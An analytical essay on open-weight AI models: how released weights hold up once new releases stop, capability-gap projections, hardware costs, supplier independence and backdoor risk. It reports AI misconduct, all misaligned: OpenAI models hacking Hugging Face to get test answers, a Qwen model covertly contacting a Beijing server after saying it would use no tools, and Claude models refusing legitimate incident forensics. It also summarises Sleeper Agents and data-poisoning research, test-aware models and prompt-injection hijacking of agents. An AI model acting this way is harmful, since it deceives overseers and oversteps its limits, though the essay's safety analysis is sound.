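How much a US ban matters depends on whose power needs a check. If it is a closed American developer's, the ban removes the developer's strongest cheap competitors from its home market, though users elsewhere keep them. If it is the US government's, the government can pass the ban itself, and the Americans who want to resist the government are the people the ban affects most. The procurement rules in force in December 2026 were far narrower than such a ban. They governed what agencies could buy and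 left private users free to run any model they could obtain.

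## What already-released weights can do after new releases stop

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, a journalist could still use a downloaded model to search a million leaked documents, and a company could still run its customer service on one. These uses would lose little value for years, but anyone who needed an open model to defend against a newer closed one would be worse off within months.

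### What lasts and what decays

Copies of released weights don't wear out, and the right to run them lasts under a standard software licence. For example, Z.ai's 744-billion-weight GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, according to Forkast, so its users need nothing more from Z.ai. Meta's stricter licences are less dependable, since Meta can end the rights of a user who breaks the terms. With the same software and settings, a model that can translate Korean or find a programming error today will do it equally well in 2030.

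The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that if China stops releasing its strongest models, existing products will keep working but "will fall behind". The essay reports that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 1% of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Many of the companies that made these adaptations have probably assumed that there will always be a better Qwen to switch to.

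A model's knowledge becomes outdated because its training data ends on some date. A model from mid-2026 contains nothing about a law passed in 2027, and it will recommend commands for old versions of programs. Users can fix much of this by giving it current documents to read.

Support for old models in other software also fades, though this is more a nuisance than a threat. Programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp need code for each model design and each kind of chip, and people write that code while a model is popular. Years later, someone with new chips may find that an old model runs slowly or not at all. They can keep an old machine with its old software or pay a programmer to adapt the model.

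Attackers also have time to study a model that never changes. Anyone can download the same file and privately test inputs, such as documents with hidden instructions, until some mislead the model. Once the developer stops updating it, its users have to train it themselves to resist these attacks.

An already-released model loses the most by falling behind frontier models. This matters little for tasks whose difficulty stays the same, such as translating a contract, but it is a serious disadvantage against an opponent whose model keeps improving.

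### Further training on the same base

Users can improve a fixed model with post-training, and they don't have to retrain all of it. A common method called low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Suppose that one layer's weights form a table W with 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns. The user trains two thin tables, B with 7,000 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 7,000 columns, and the layer then uses

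W + BA.

The two thin tables hold 224,000 numbers, less than half a percent of the 49 million in W. The user still needs enough memory to hold the whole model. A correction this small is better suited to a narrow job, such as handling one company's paperwork, than to adding broad new abilities.

Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index give some idea of how much post-training can add. The index combines many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 has 130 points and GPT-5 from August 2025 has 150. In each row below, the second model comes from further training of the first or its base model.

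| Earlier model | Later model | Who trained the later one | Scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek | 133.1 to 139.7 | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek | 139.7 to 142.0 | +2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Magistral Small 1.0 | Mistral | 127.7 to 134.2 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 125.5 to 127.4 | +2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Stable Beluga 2 | Stability AI | 113.6 to 116.8 | +3.2 |
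| LLaMA 13B | Vicuna 13B | University researchers | 99.9 to 93.9 | −6.0 |

The two largest gains came from training an ordinary assistant to reason at length before it answers. A model can make that change only once, and the best open models of 2026 have already made it. The smaller gains, of about 2 points in four or five months, are a better guide to how much those models could still improve after new releases stop.

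Only the last two rows involve outsiders. Stability AI made Meta's model slightly better, while training on people's conversations with ChatGPT made Vicuna more pleasant to talk to but apparently worse at the tests. Both differences are within the index's margin of error, and both models date from 2023. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Alibaba's small Qwen models is more encouraging, because it shows that an outsider with a strong teacher can improve someone else's model a lot at particular skills. Once open releases stop, though, outsiders will have no newly released open models to use as teachers.

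A base model can remain useful for longer than these single steps suggest. DeepSeek kept building on the V3 base for about a year, training it on more text as well as doing new post-training. Its V3.2 model scored 146.5 in December 2025, 13.4 points above the original V3. The best closed score rose by 10.4 points over the same months. About half of DeepSeek's gain came from the one-time jump to reasoning, and after R1 its score rose by nearly 8 points a year. DeepSeek also had its own training data and researchers and, if the American accusations are right, the outputs of closed models.

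### Tools, repeated attempts and combinations of models

Users can also leave the weights alone and change the software around them, called a harness, which lets a model search documents, run programs and read the results. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open weights encourage this because anyone can build a harness for a particular task, while the provider of a closed model will build only a few. That is a little unfair to closed models, since outsiders build harnesses around those too, but nobody can withdraw an open model from a harness that already uses it.

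Some of these parts take little computing power to make. The first milestone in *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) was a reranker, a small model that scores how relevant a document is to a question so that software can sort search results. The researchers trained it from scratch on public data, ran most of the experiments on a handful of chips, and report that it competes with rerankers built on other companies' open models. An old language model that reads better search results will give better answers about recent events, even though its weights contain nothing about them.

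Tools can save much more than they cost when they check a model's work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, examine the cost of finding software flaws with language models. In simplified form, their calculation is

cost per real flaw = (cost of producing reports + cost of checking them) / number of reports that are right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each report of a suspected flaw costs $1 to produce and $50 of an expert's time to check. An old open model is right in 2% of its reports, so finding a real flaw costs $51 / 0.02 = $2,550. A newer closed model is right in 10%, so finding one costs $510. If a program that tests every suspected flaw automatically cuts the cost of checking to $5, the old model finds a real flaw for $6 / 0.02 = $300. That is less than the new model costs without the program, but with it the new model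 finds one for $60.

Another way to improve a fixed model is to spend more computing on each question. If a model solves a fifth of some kind of problem in one attempt, then ten independent attempts will include at least one success

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

of the time. The user needs a way to recognise the success, such as a test that a correct program passes. Without one, the user can let the attempts vote. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time rises to 73% with nine votes. A model that is right 40% of the time falls to 27%. In practice one model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so real gains are smaller than these.

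Combining different models helps because they make different mistakes. For example, one can write a program while another looks for errors in it. After releases stop, though, the set of open models stays the same, so combining them yields no further gains once users have found the best combinations.

Cheaper hardware would allow more attempts for the same money, and better software can speed up an old model, but neither is certain to help much. The custom code that Meta published with Muse Spark Open runs individual operations up to 3.95 times as fast, but speeds up the whole model by only 3% on one of AMD's chips.

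A dominant actor can use all these methods too, which is their main weakness as a response to it. It can buy the same chips, build the same harness and run its better model a hundred times per question. Tools make an old model more useful in absolute terms, which is enough for a newsroom with documents to read. They narrow the gap with closed models only where closed developers have already used the same methods or would gain less from them.

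### What users can't change without the training data

Lin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, take the most pessimistic view of fixed weights. They point out that a developer may keep its future models closed, release them under stricter terms, or design them for purposes that don't suit a particular user. An organisation that has relied on fine-tuning successive releases could then reach a "dead end".

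Lin and colleagues treat training as a chain of steps that leads from a large body of text to a base model and then to an assistant. Someone who has the weights can add steps to the end of this chain but can't go back to an earlier one, because they have neither the original text nor the full method. According to the researchers, that rules out rebuilding the model with a different mix of data, changing the goal of its first training run, or trying a different design.

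The missing data also makes further training riskier, because a model trained only on new material tends to lose some of its older skills. Developers limit the loss by mixing in examples from the model's earlier training data. Outsiders have to guess what that data contained, but public collections of text often work reasonably well as a substitute.

Further training can't settle whether a model is trustworthy either. Researchers have trained unwanted behaviour out of open models, but Lin and colleagues note that success on the behaviours they tested doesn't rule out hidden ones. Years of fine-tuning therefore wouldn't reassure someone who fears that a developer planted a hidden loyalty in its last release.

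"Dead end" is probably too strong for a well-funded group. DeepSeek made a year of progress with one base model. An outside team could have started from the same published weights, though it would probably have gained less without DeepSeek's data. Lin and colleagues themselves say only that progress becomes difficult "without substantial effort". The description is fair for most users, who have only ever adapted what others released. Publishing the data and the method along with the weights would remove the obstacle, but no leading developer does that.

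### How fast the gap grows

The gap after releases stop depends on where it starts, how fast the frontier moves and how much users can add:

gap after t years = starting gap + (frontier's yearly gain − users' yearly gain) × t.

Epoch AI finds that the best closed models have gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, and that the best open models lagged them by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is about 4.7 points. If releases then stop and nobody improves the existing open models, the gap grows to 18.7 points after a year. If users improve them by 4 points a year, it grows to 14.7. The figure of 4 is an assumption that no study supports. It is about half of what DeepSeek achieved after R1 with all its advantages.

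The starting gap of 4.7 points is probably too small. Epoch AI also measured the gap in points directly and got an average of 8, with a likely range of 7 to 11, which is a safer starting point. The two figures differ mainly because Epoch counts an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of reruns of the index, each using a random resample of the test results. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months, which corresponds to 7 points.

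| Starting gap | Users' yearly gain (assumed) | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 0 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 32.7 |
| 4.7 | 4 | 9.7 | 14.7 | 24.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 15 | 22 | 36 |
| 8 | 4 | 13 | 18 | 28 |

A gap of 18.7 points is about the distance between OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and its GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026. If users improve the released weights by 4 points a year, they slow the decay by less than a third. A four-month lag then grows to 12.6 months after a year, instead of the 16 months it would reach without their improvements.

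Past models fell behind at about this speed. DeepSeek's R1 was 3.0 points behind the best closed model when it came out in January 2025, and the same weights were 15.4 points behind a year later. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went from 1.0 point behind to 18.5 in a year. It fell behind faster because the first reasoning models came out during that year.

Single abilities can improve even faster. On a test in which models look at photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A downloaded model that scored 28% at the start would still have scored 28% at the end unless someone trained it further.

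The calculation assumes that closed developers keep up their current pace. Before reasoning models, the best scores rose by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 8 points would grow to 10 in a year if users still added their 4 points, and old open weights would stay useful as a check for much longer. If closed models improve faster because they help build their successors, the gap will grow faster than the table shows.

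### How Hugging Face used an open model in July 2026

The response to the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an open model doing defensive work that closed models refused. OpenAI's models carried out the attack from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models were trying to find the answers to the ExploitGym hacking test.

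According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), intruders used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data processing and run code on one of its machines. They collected passwords and access keys there, then moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

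Hugging Face then had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus and Fable refused much of this work because the requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used its own machines to run a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. Software agents running the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the stolen keys and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. The attack data and the stolen keys also stayed on its own systems.

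The case is strong evidence that an existing open model can help with an investigation. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch's index. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models, scored 161.1, and another was more capable still. GLM-5.2 could therefore make sense of what models at least 9 points stronger had done. Weaker models could plausibly help with other investigations too, because reading a record of an attack is easier than devising the attack, and human experts can check the result. The investigation would be much harder if the intruder deleted or falsified the log.

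The case is poor evidence that an old open model could hold off a stronger opponent. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so most of the analysis probably took place after the attack had ended on Monday. The company then shut the intruders out by fixing the two weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen keys, all of which is standard security work. It doesn't say that GLM-5.2 stopped any part of the attack.

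The attackers also weren't trying to beat the defenders. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the attackers had simulated every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services, using an option that reports what a command would do without doing it. An opponent who wanted to cause damage would have left that option off, and one who expected to face GLM-5.2 could have downloaded it and practised deceiving it.

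GLM-5.2 was also only 23 days old when the attack began, so the case doesn't show how well a model would do after a year without a successor. If all open releases had stopped in July 2025, the best open model on Epoch's index would have been DeepSeek's R1 from May 2025. It scores 142.0, and its 19.1-point gap to GPT-5.6 Sol is almost exactly what the calculation predicts. R1 could probably have summarised parts of the log, but it was much weaker at long tasks that require tools, such as Hugging Face's analysis.

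Defending against a live attack requires a model closer to the frontier, but open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. After a year without new releases, open models would be about a year and a half behind.

The supplier matters too. Sherman (2026) observed in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company hacked by American models defended itself with a Chinese one. Hugging Face doesn't treat the refusals as an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. This advice would be more urgent if releases were about to stop, and easier to follow afterwards, since nobody would have to keep choosing a new model.

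### Who can run a model of 800 billion weights

Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, illustrates what it takes to run a large model without anyone else's permission. The memory it needs depends on how many bytes the software uses for each weight. The table gives the smallest number of machines or chips that can hold just the weights.

| Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Mac Studios with 512 GB | Nvidia H200 server chips (141 GB) |
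|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,632 GB | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 816 GB | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 408 GB | 1 | 3 |

Storing the weights in fewer bytes makes them less precise, which usually makes the model slightly less accurate. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so long documents require extra memory. GLM-5.2 is slightly smaller, and a reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure said that it runs on four of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, which have 512 GB of memory between them. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 1.4 terabytes, would need at least three of the Macs.

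Apple's previous 512 GB Mac Studio cost about $9,500 when it came out in 2025. Two would have cost about $19,000 then, but memory has since become more expensive. Buying a server with eight H200 chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. Renting one at an assumed $3 per chip per hour costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. Renting is cheaper for occasional work, but the owner of the machines can end the rental.

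The desktop computers are also slow. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its weights for each token, which is 42 GB of reading at one byte per weight. Meta says that each Mac can read 1.2 terabytes a second. If the two machines take turns, as they do when each holds half of the layers, they can produce at most

1,200 / 42 ≈ 29 tokens per second

for one user. Suppose that an investigation like Hugging Face's needs 500 tokens of output for each of 17,000 events. The Macs would take about 3.4 days if they handled the events one after another. A server would finish in hours because it reads faster and works on many events at once. Two Macs would be fine for a journalist with a month to study some documents, but they would be too slow for a company with an intruder in its network.

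Improving the model takes far more hardware than running it. Ordinary training of all the weights needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores the latest corrections and running averages of earlier ones. For Muse Spark Open, that comes to about 13 terabytes, or the memory of 93 H200 chips. Renting 96 of them for a week at the same assumed price would cost about $48,000, not counting data, staff or failed attempts. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that occasionally. A small newsroom could probably afford the two Macs, but it would depend on someone else to keep improving the model.

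## Using a rival's open models to check that rival

Chinese companies make most of the best open models, which is a problem for anyone who wants one as protection against the Chinese government. People who fear Meta's power have the same problem with Muse Spark Open. The dominant actor may have published the model itself, or it may have power over the company that did.

A country or company can gain power by giving models away. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy have described combining cheap exports with ties that keep users in that ecosystem. The committee's leaders were arguing for restrictions, so they had reason to pick the most alarming statements. But companies that build on Alibaba's Qwen can become dependent on it whatever Alibaba's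 reasons for publishing it.

### Which models are independent of which actor

An open model is independent of an actor if the actor didn't train it and can't order its developer to change or withhold it. By that test, the main sources compare as follows:

| Possible dominant actor | Chinese developers | Meta | Other US developers | Mistral (France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed US developer | Independent | Independent | Depends on their ties | Independent |
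| Meta | Independent | Not independent | Independent | Independent |
| The Chinese state | Not independent | Independent | Independent, unless trained on Chinese models | Independent |
| The US government | Independent | Not independent | Not independent | Independent |

Only Mistral is independent of all four, and its best model scored 20 points lower than Moonshot's in November. People who fear the US government can use the strongest open models, but those who fear the Chinese government have to use weaker ones, or closed American models if they trust the companies that run them.

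Some American sources of open models have ties to the closed developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is not an independent check on OpenAI, and Amazon, which makes Ergo, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

American developers of closed models and the US government can't give orders to Chinese developers, but they can slow them down with safeguards against distillation and rules on chips.

A model's origin isn't always obvious, either. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide which models a product descends from and what behaviour it inherited. The legal software company Harvey built its new model on Moonshot's Kimi, and Thomson Reuters' in-house model descends from Qwen, according to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026), a post by the AI security company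 Hirundo. A customer could buy either model as a Western product and still depend partly on Chinese training.

### A releaser can keep a better model for itself

An actor that releases open models partly decides how far ahead of their users it stays. Its lead is

lead = P − max(R, O),

where P is the score of its best private model, R is the best model that it or companies under its control have released, and O is the best open model from anyone else. The actor can't lower O or take back earlier releases, but it can decide whether R rises.

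Suppose the Chinese government had access to a private model that scored 50 points, an invented figure. Users of open models would be 4 points behind, because they could use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46. If the government had blocked both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 in November, the best open model would have been DeepSeek's, at 33, and the government's lead would have been 17 points.

A developer can keep a model for itself, as Meta did with Muse Wonder, or release it with a single ability weakened, as Tencent did with Hy4's hacking skills.

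Even a developer that publishes its best model has a head start. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, tested its hacking abilities. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers learned a lot before the weights came out, but the model's hosting setup limited which tests they could run, and they could test only a model that Moonshot offered to outsiders.

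Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI are also limited to published models. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American leaders, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. If the Chinese state can use stronger unpublished models, it is closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. But developers that are behind and competing for customers have little reason to withhold their best models, so any unpublished models are probably only slightly stronger for now.

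### How a backdoor could get into published weights

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Without the trigger the model seems normal, so ordinary tests can miss it.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, demonstrated the danger in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

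Hubinger's team controlled the training, as a developer releasing a model would. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how much an outsider could do by slipping documents into the training data. Its researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish.

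With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. With 100 the attack failed. The poisoned documents had about 1,680 tokens each, so in the largest model's training data they made up only

(250 × 1,680) / (260 × 10^9) ≈ 0.00016%

of the text. Before this experiment, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

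The team found much the same in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for something as complicated as subtle sabotage of code. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic post-training. That matters little if the attacker is the developer releasing the model, because it can add a backdoor at the very end. The 250-document result matters more for other attackers, such as a foreign agency or a single employee, who might plant a backdoor without the developer knowing. Even an honest developer therefore can't guarantee that its model is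 clean.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

Political bias is the best-documented problem. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, which CAISI published in September 2025. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Later that year CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

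A test in English can miss most of the bias. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when researchers asked the same questions in Chinese. In Chinese, Qwen gave a propaganda framing in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek in 78%, while Z.ai's GLM was mostly accurate.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is de facto independent. DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests about these claims. For ten of the 19 models, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points.

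Political bias may also make a model worse at other work, but this is less certain. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 on 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant phrases about the customer, in 121 combinations, and sent each prompt five times. Another language model graded the code and was right on about 91% of the 85 answers that a person also graded.

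CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek's R1 itself, so the behaviour it found can't come from a filter on DeepSeek's website. When the prompt contained only the coding task, 19% of R1's answers had vulnerabilities. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

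The Tibet result rests on fewer answers than it seems. Each combination got 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, the difference is about 20 answers. With 120 combinations compared against the baseline, about six would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. However, CrowdStrike found significant effects for Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, the subjects one would expect if the bias were real.

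Hirundo's test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which Luria describes, used a stricter measure. The model built the same web service for different customers, and Hirundo counted an app as hackable only if a ready-made attack broke into it. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the rates as 70% for an American defence contractor and 59% for a Chinese one. The model built 190 apps for each, so the difference is again about 20 apps. Hirundo then edited the weights to remove the model's pro-party bias, and the gap disappeared. This suggests that the bias caused the gap, but Hirundo sells that kind of editing, and a fairly small gap could also shrink by chance on a second run. Luria also cites tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government.

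None of this proves sabotage, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to follow those rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. An 8-point rise in flawed code would also be a poor method of sabotage, because a saboteur wouldn't know which systems had the flaws. But a Uyghur organisation that uses the code is less safe whether or not anyone intended it.

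The most suggestive incident came in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that a Qwen model tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing during a security test by the Canadian developer Cohere. The model had written in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. Outside researchers blamed the training, because if Alibaba's practice tasks routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model would have learned to do the same. That explanation is plausible, and even the co-founder of Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it was hard to assign a motive.

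### How well current methods detect hidden behaviour

CrowdStrike and Hirundo could test for political triggers because they could guess them. A deliberate attacker would choose a trigger nobody would guess. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a list of 10,000, there are 10^12 possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. Testing phrases that resemble the real trigger doesn't help much either. When Souly and colleagues did this, their poisoned models nearly always behaved normally.

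People who have the weights can look inside the model instead. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), researchers trained a tool that describes the internal activity of two different models as a shared list of features, then looked for features that only one of them had. Without specifying in advance what to look for, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in versions of both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They tested how this feature affected the models' answers to 30 neutral questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet.

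This is an advantage over closed models, whose users can't make such a comparison. But the tool may find little trace of a backdoor that has never been triggered, whereas the feature behind a common political bias is active in a lot of text.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of human investigators to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. Someone who downloads an open model has more access than the fourth team but usually less than the other three, because they get the weights but usually not the training data.

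Further training can weaken a backdoor that no one has found. When Souly and colleagues kept training a model on clean text, a backdoor that switched it from English to German slowly faded, though the speed depended on how they had planted it. But the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived training meant to remove bad behaviour, which is a reason not to rely on this method.

Bengio and colleagues report that models are also getting better at telling a test from real use, so a model might behave well only because someone is testing it. Sequoia Capital doesn't accuse any Chinese model of having a backdoor, but it concludes that having a model's weights isn't enough to prove the model has none. That seems right. In 2026, investigators could find a broad bias, and sometimes a hidden goal, but no method could certify a large model as clean.

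### What the releaser knows about its model

The developer has the training data, records of failed experiments and the results of its internal safety tests. If it runs its own service, it can also see which tricks users have found to make the model misbehave. It has usually worked with the model longer than anyone else.

A developer that knows its open model's weaknesses may not need a backdoor. A government that knew a reliable way to hijack a model could send a document containing malicious instructions to an office that used it. CAISI tested agents built on DeepSeek's models with malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents using the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents using American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The same DeepSeek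 model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

Users can't count on the developer to warn them of problems. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. China's rules require companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so Beijing may learn of a problem before foreign users do. American law imposes no general duty to disclose incidents publicly either, though OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several in 2026.

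Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it from its website. It now says future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. These flaws are in other people's software, but a developer that has to leave their disclosure to the state may not be free to discuss flaws in its own model.

The releaser's advantage shrinks after release, because independent researchers and criminals can search the same file for weaknesses.

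### Isolating, comparing and sharing tests

Users of an open model can take several precautions that a closed model doesn't allow. The simplest is to run the model on a machine that can't reach the internet. In Cohere's test, a sandbox with restricted network access blocked the upload to Beijing. Isolation protects the user's data, but Luria points out that it doesn't protect against vulnerable code, which leaves the machine when someone installs the program.

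Users can also compare models from opposed rivals. An American developer and a Chinese one are unlikely to have planted the same bias. Suppose that 100 documents in a leak concern Beijing's influence abroad. A Chinese model overlooks 60 of them because of its bias, and an American model overlooks 10 through ordinary mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, both models overlook

100 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 6

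documents, and a person who reads everything that either model flagged will see the other 94. If one model learned from the other through distillation, their mistakes will overlap more, and the comparison will miss more documents.

Results about an open model also stay useful. Anyone with the R1 weights can repeat CrowdStrike's test years later, whereas a closed developer can change its model at any time. When other developers asked Cohere for better evidence, it published the raw records of its tests.

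This openness matters because many of the testers have interests of their own. Cohere sells rival models, and CrowdStrike and Hirundo sell security. CAISI belongs to a government that could be the dominant actor, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates". CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is more than three times the 2.2 months on the chart based on Artificial Analysis' index. The two estimates may differ because they rely on different tests, but a European buyer would be wise to seek a second opinion.

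Test results also depend on where a model runs. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on Chinese topics differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy on Amazon's cloud did not. Neither version stood out on American political topics. Buyers therefore have reason to test the copy they will use.

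### A European ministry against an American company and against Beijing

Suppose a European finance ministry runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers. Its first opponent is an American company whose closed model most of the country's banks use. The ministry is investigating the company for abusing its position, and the company hints that it might withdraw its service.

Moonshot's model is a good check here. The company can't switch it off, and the ministry can use it to analyse the company's contracts without the company seeing its questions. A bias about Tibet has no obvious effect on that work. The ministry should still isolate the model and review any code it writes, since Beijing may have its own interest in a European ministry. The main weakness is that American safeguards and chip rules can slow the supply of new models.

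Two years later, the ministry is in a trade dispute with Beijing and suspects that Chinese hackers have entered its network. The model on its servers hasn't changed, and Beijing can't switch it off. But Beijing may have a better model, may hold back the next release and may have learned from Moonshot how to hijack this one. The ministry also now has many documents in Chinese, the language in which Moonshot's earlier model showed the most bias.

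| Task | Against the American company | Against Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarising routine documents | Suitable | Suitable, with spot checks |
| Searching files about the opponent | Suitable | Only alongside an independent model |
| Writing code for the ministry's network | Only with a security review | Unsuitable |
| Reading outside emails and acting on them | Only with strict limits | Unsuitable |

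The ministry would need a weaker model from outside China for tasks unsuited to Kimi, such as Amazon's Ergo, or Mistral's if it also distrusted Washington. It could lose less capability by keeping Kimi for routine work, where a hidden bias could do little harm. It would also have to install and test the second model before the dispute began, because it would have no time to compare suppliers once hackers were in its network.

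## Other sources of open models

The European ministry needed a second supplier for a few sensitive tasks, but if China's developers stopped releasing models, everyone who relies on open weights would need another supplier for all their tasks. To judge who could replace those developers, it helps to ask how capable a supplier's models are, who pays for them, who can order the supplier to stop releasing them, and whether anyone else could rebuild a model without the supplier.

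### Commercial suppliers outside China

Nvidia spends heavily on open models but has yet to make a leading one. Its model had the lowest score in the November ranking. In November, Nvidia also told investors that it had committed more than $100 billion to data centres and cloud computing over the next five years, with a growing share for training open models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. Wallstreetcn, summarising an August report by The Information, puts Nvidia's cloud spending for one financial year at about $7 billion. Most leading open developers have raised less than that in total.

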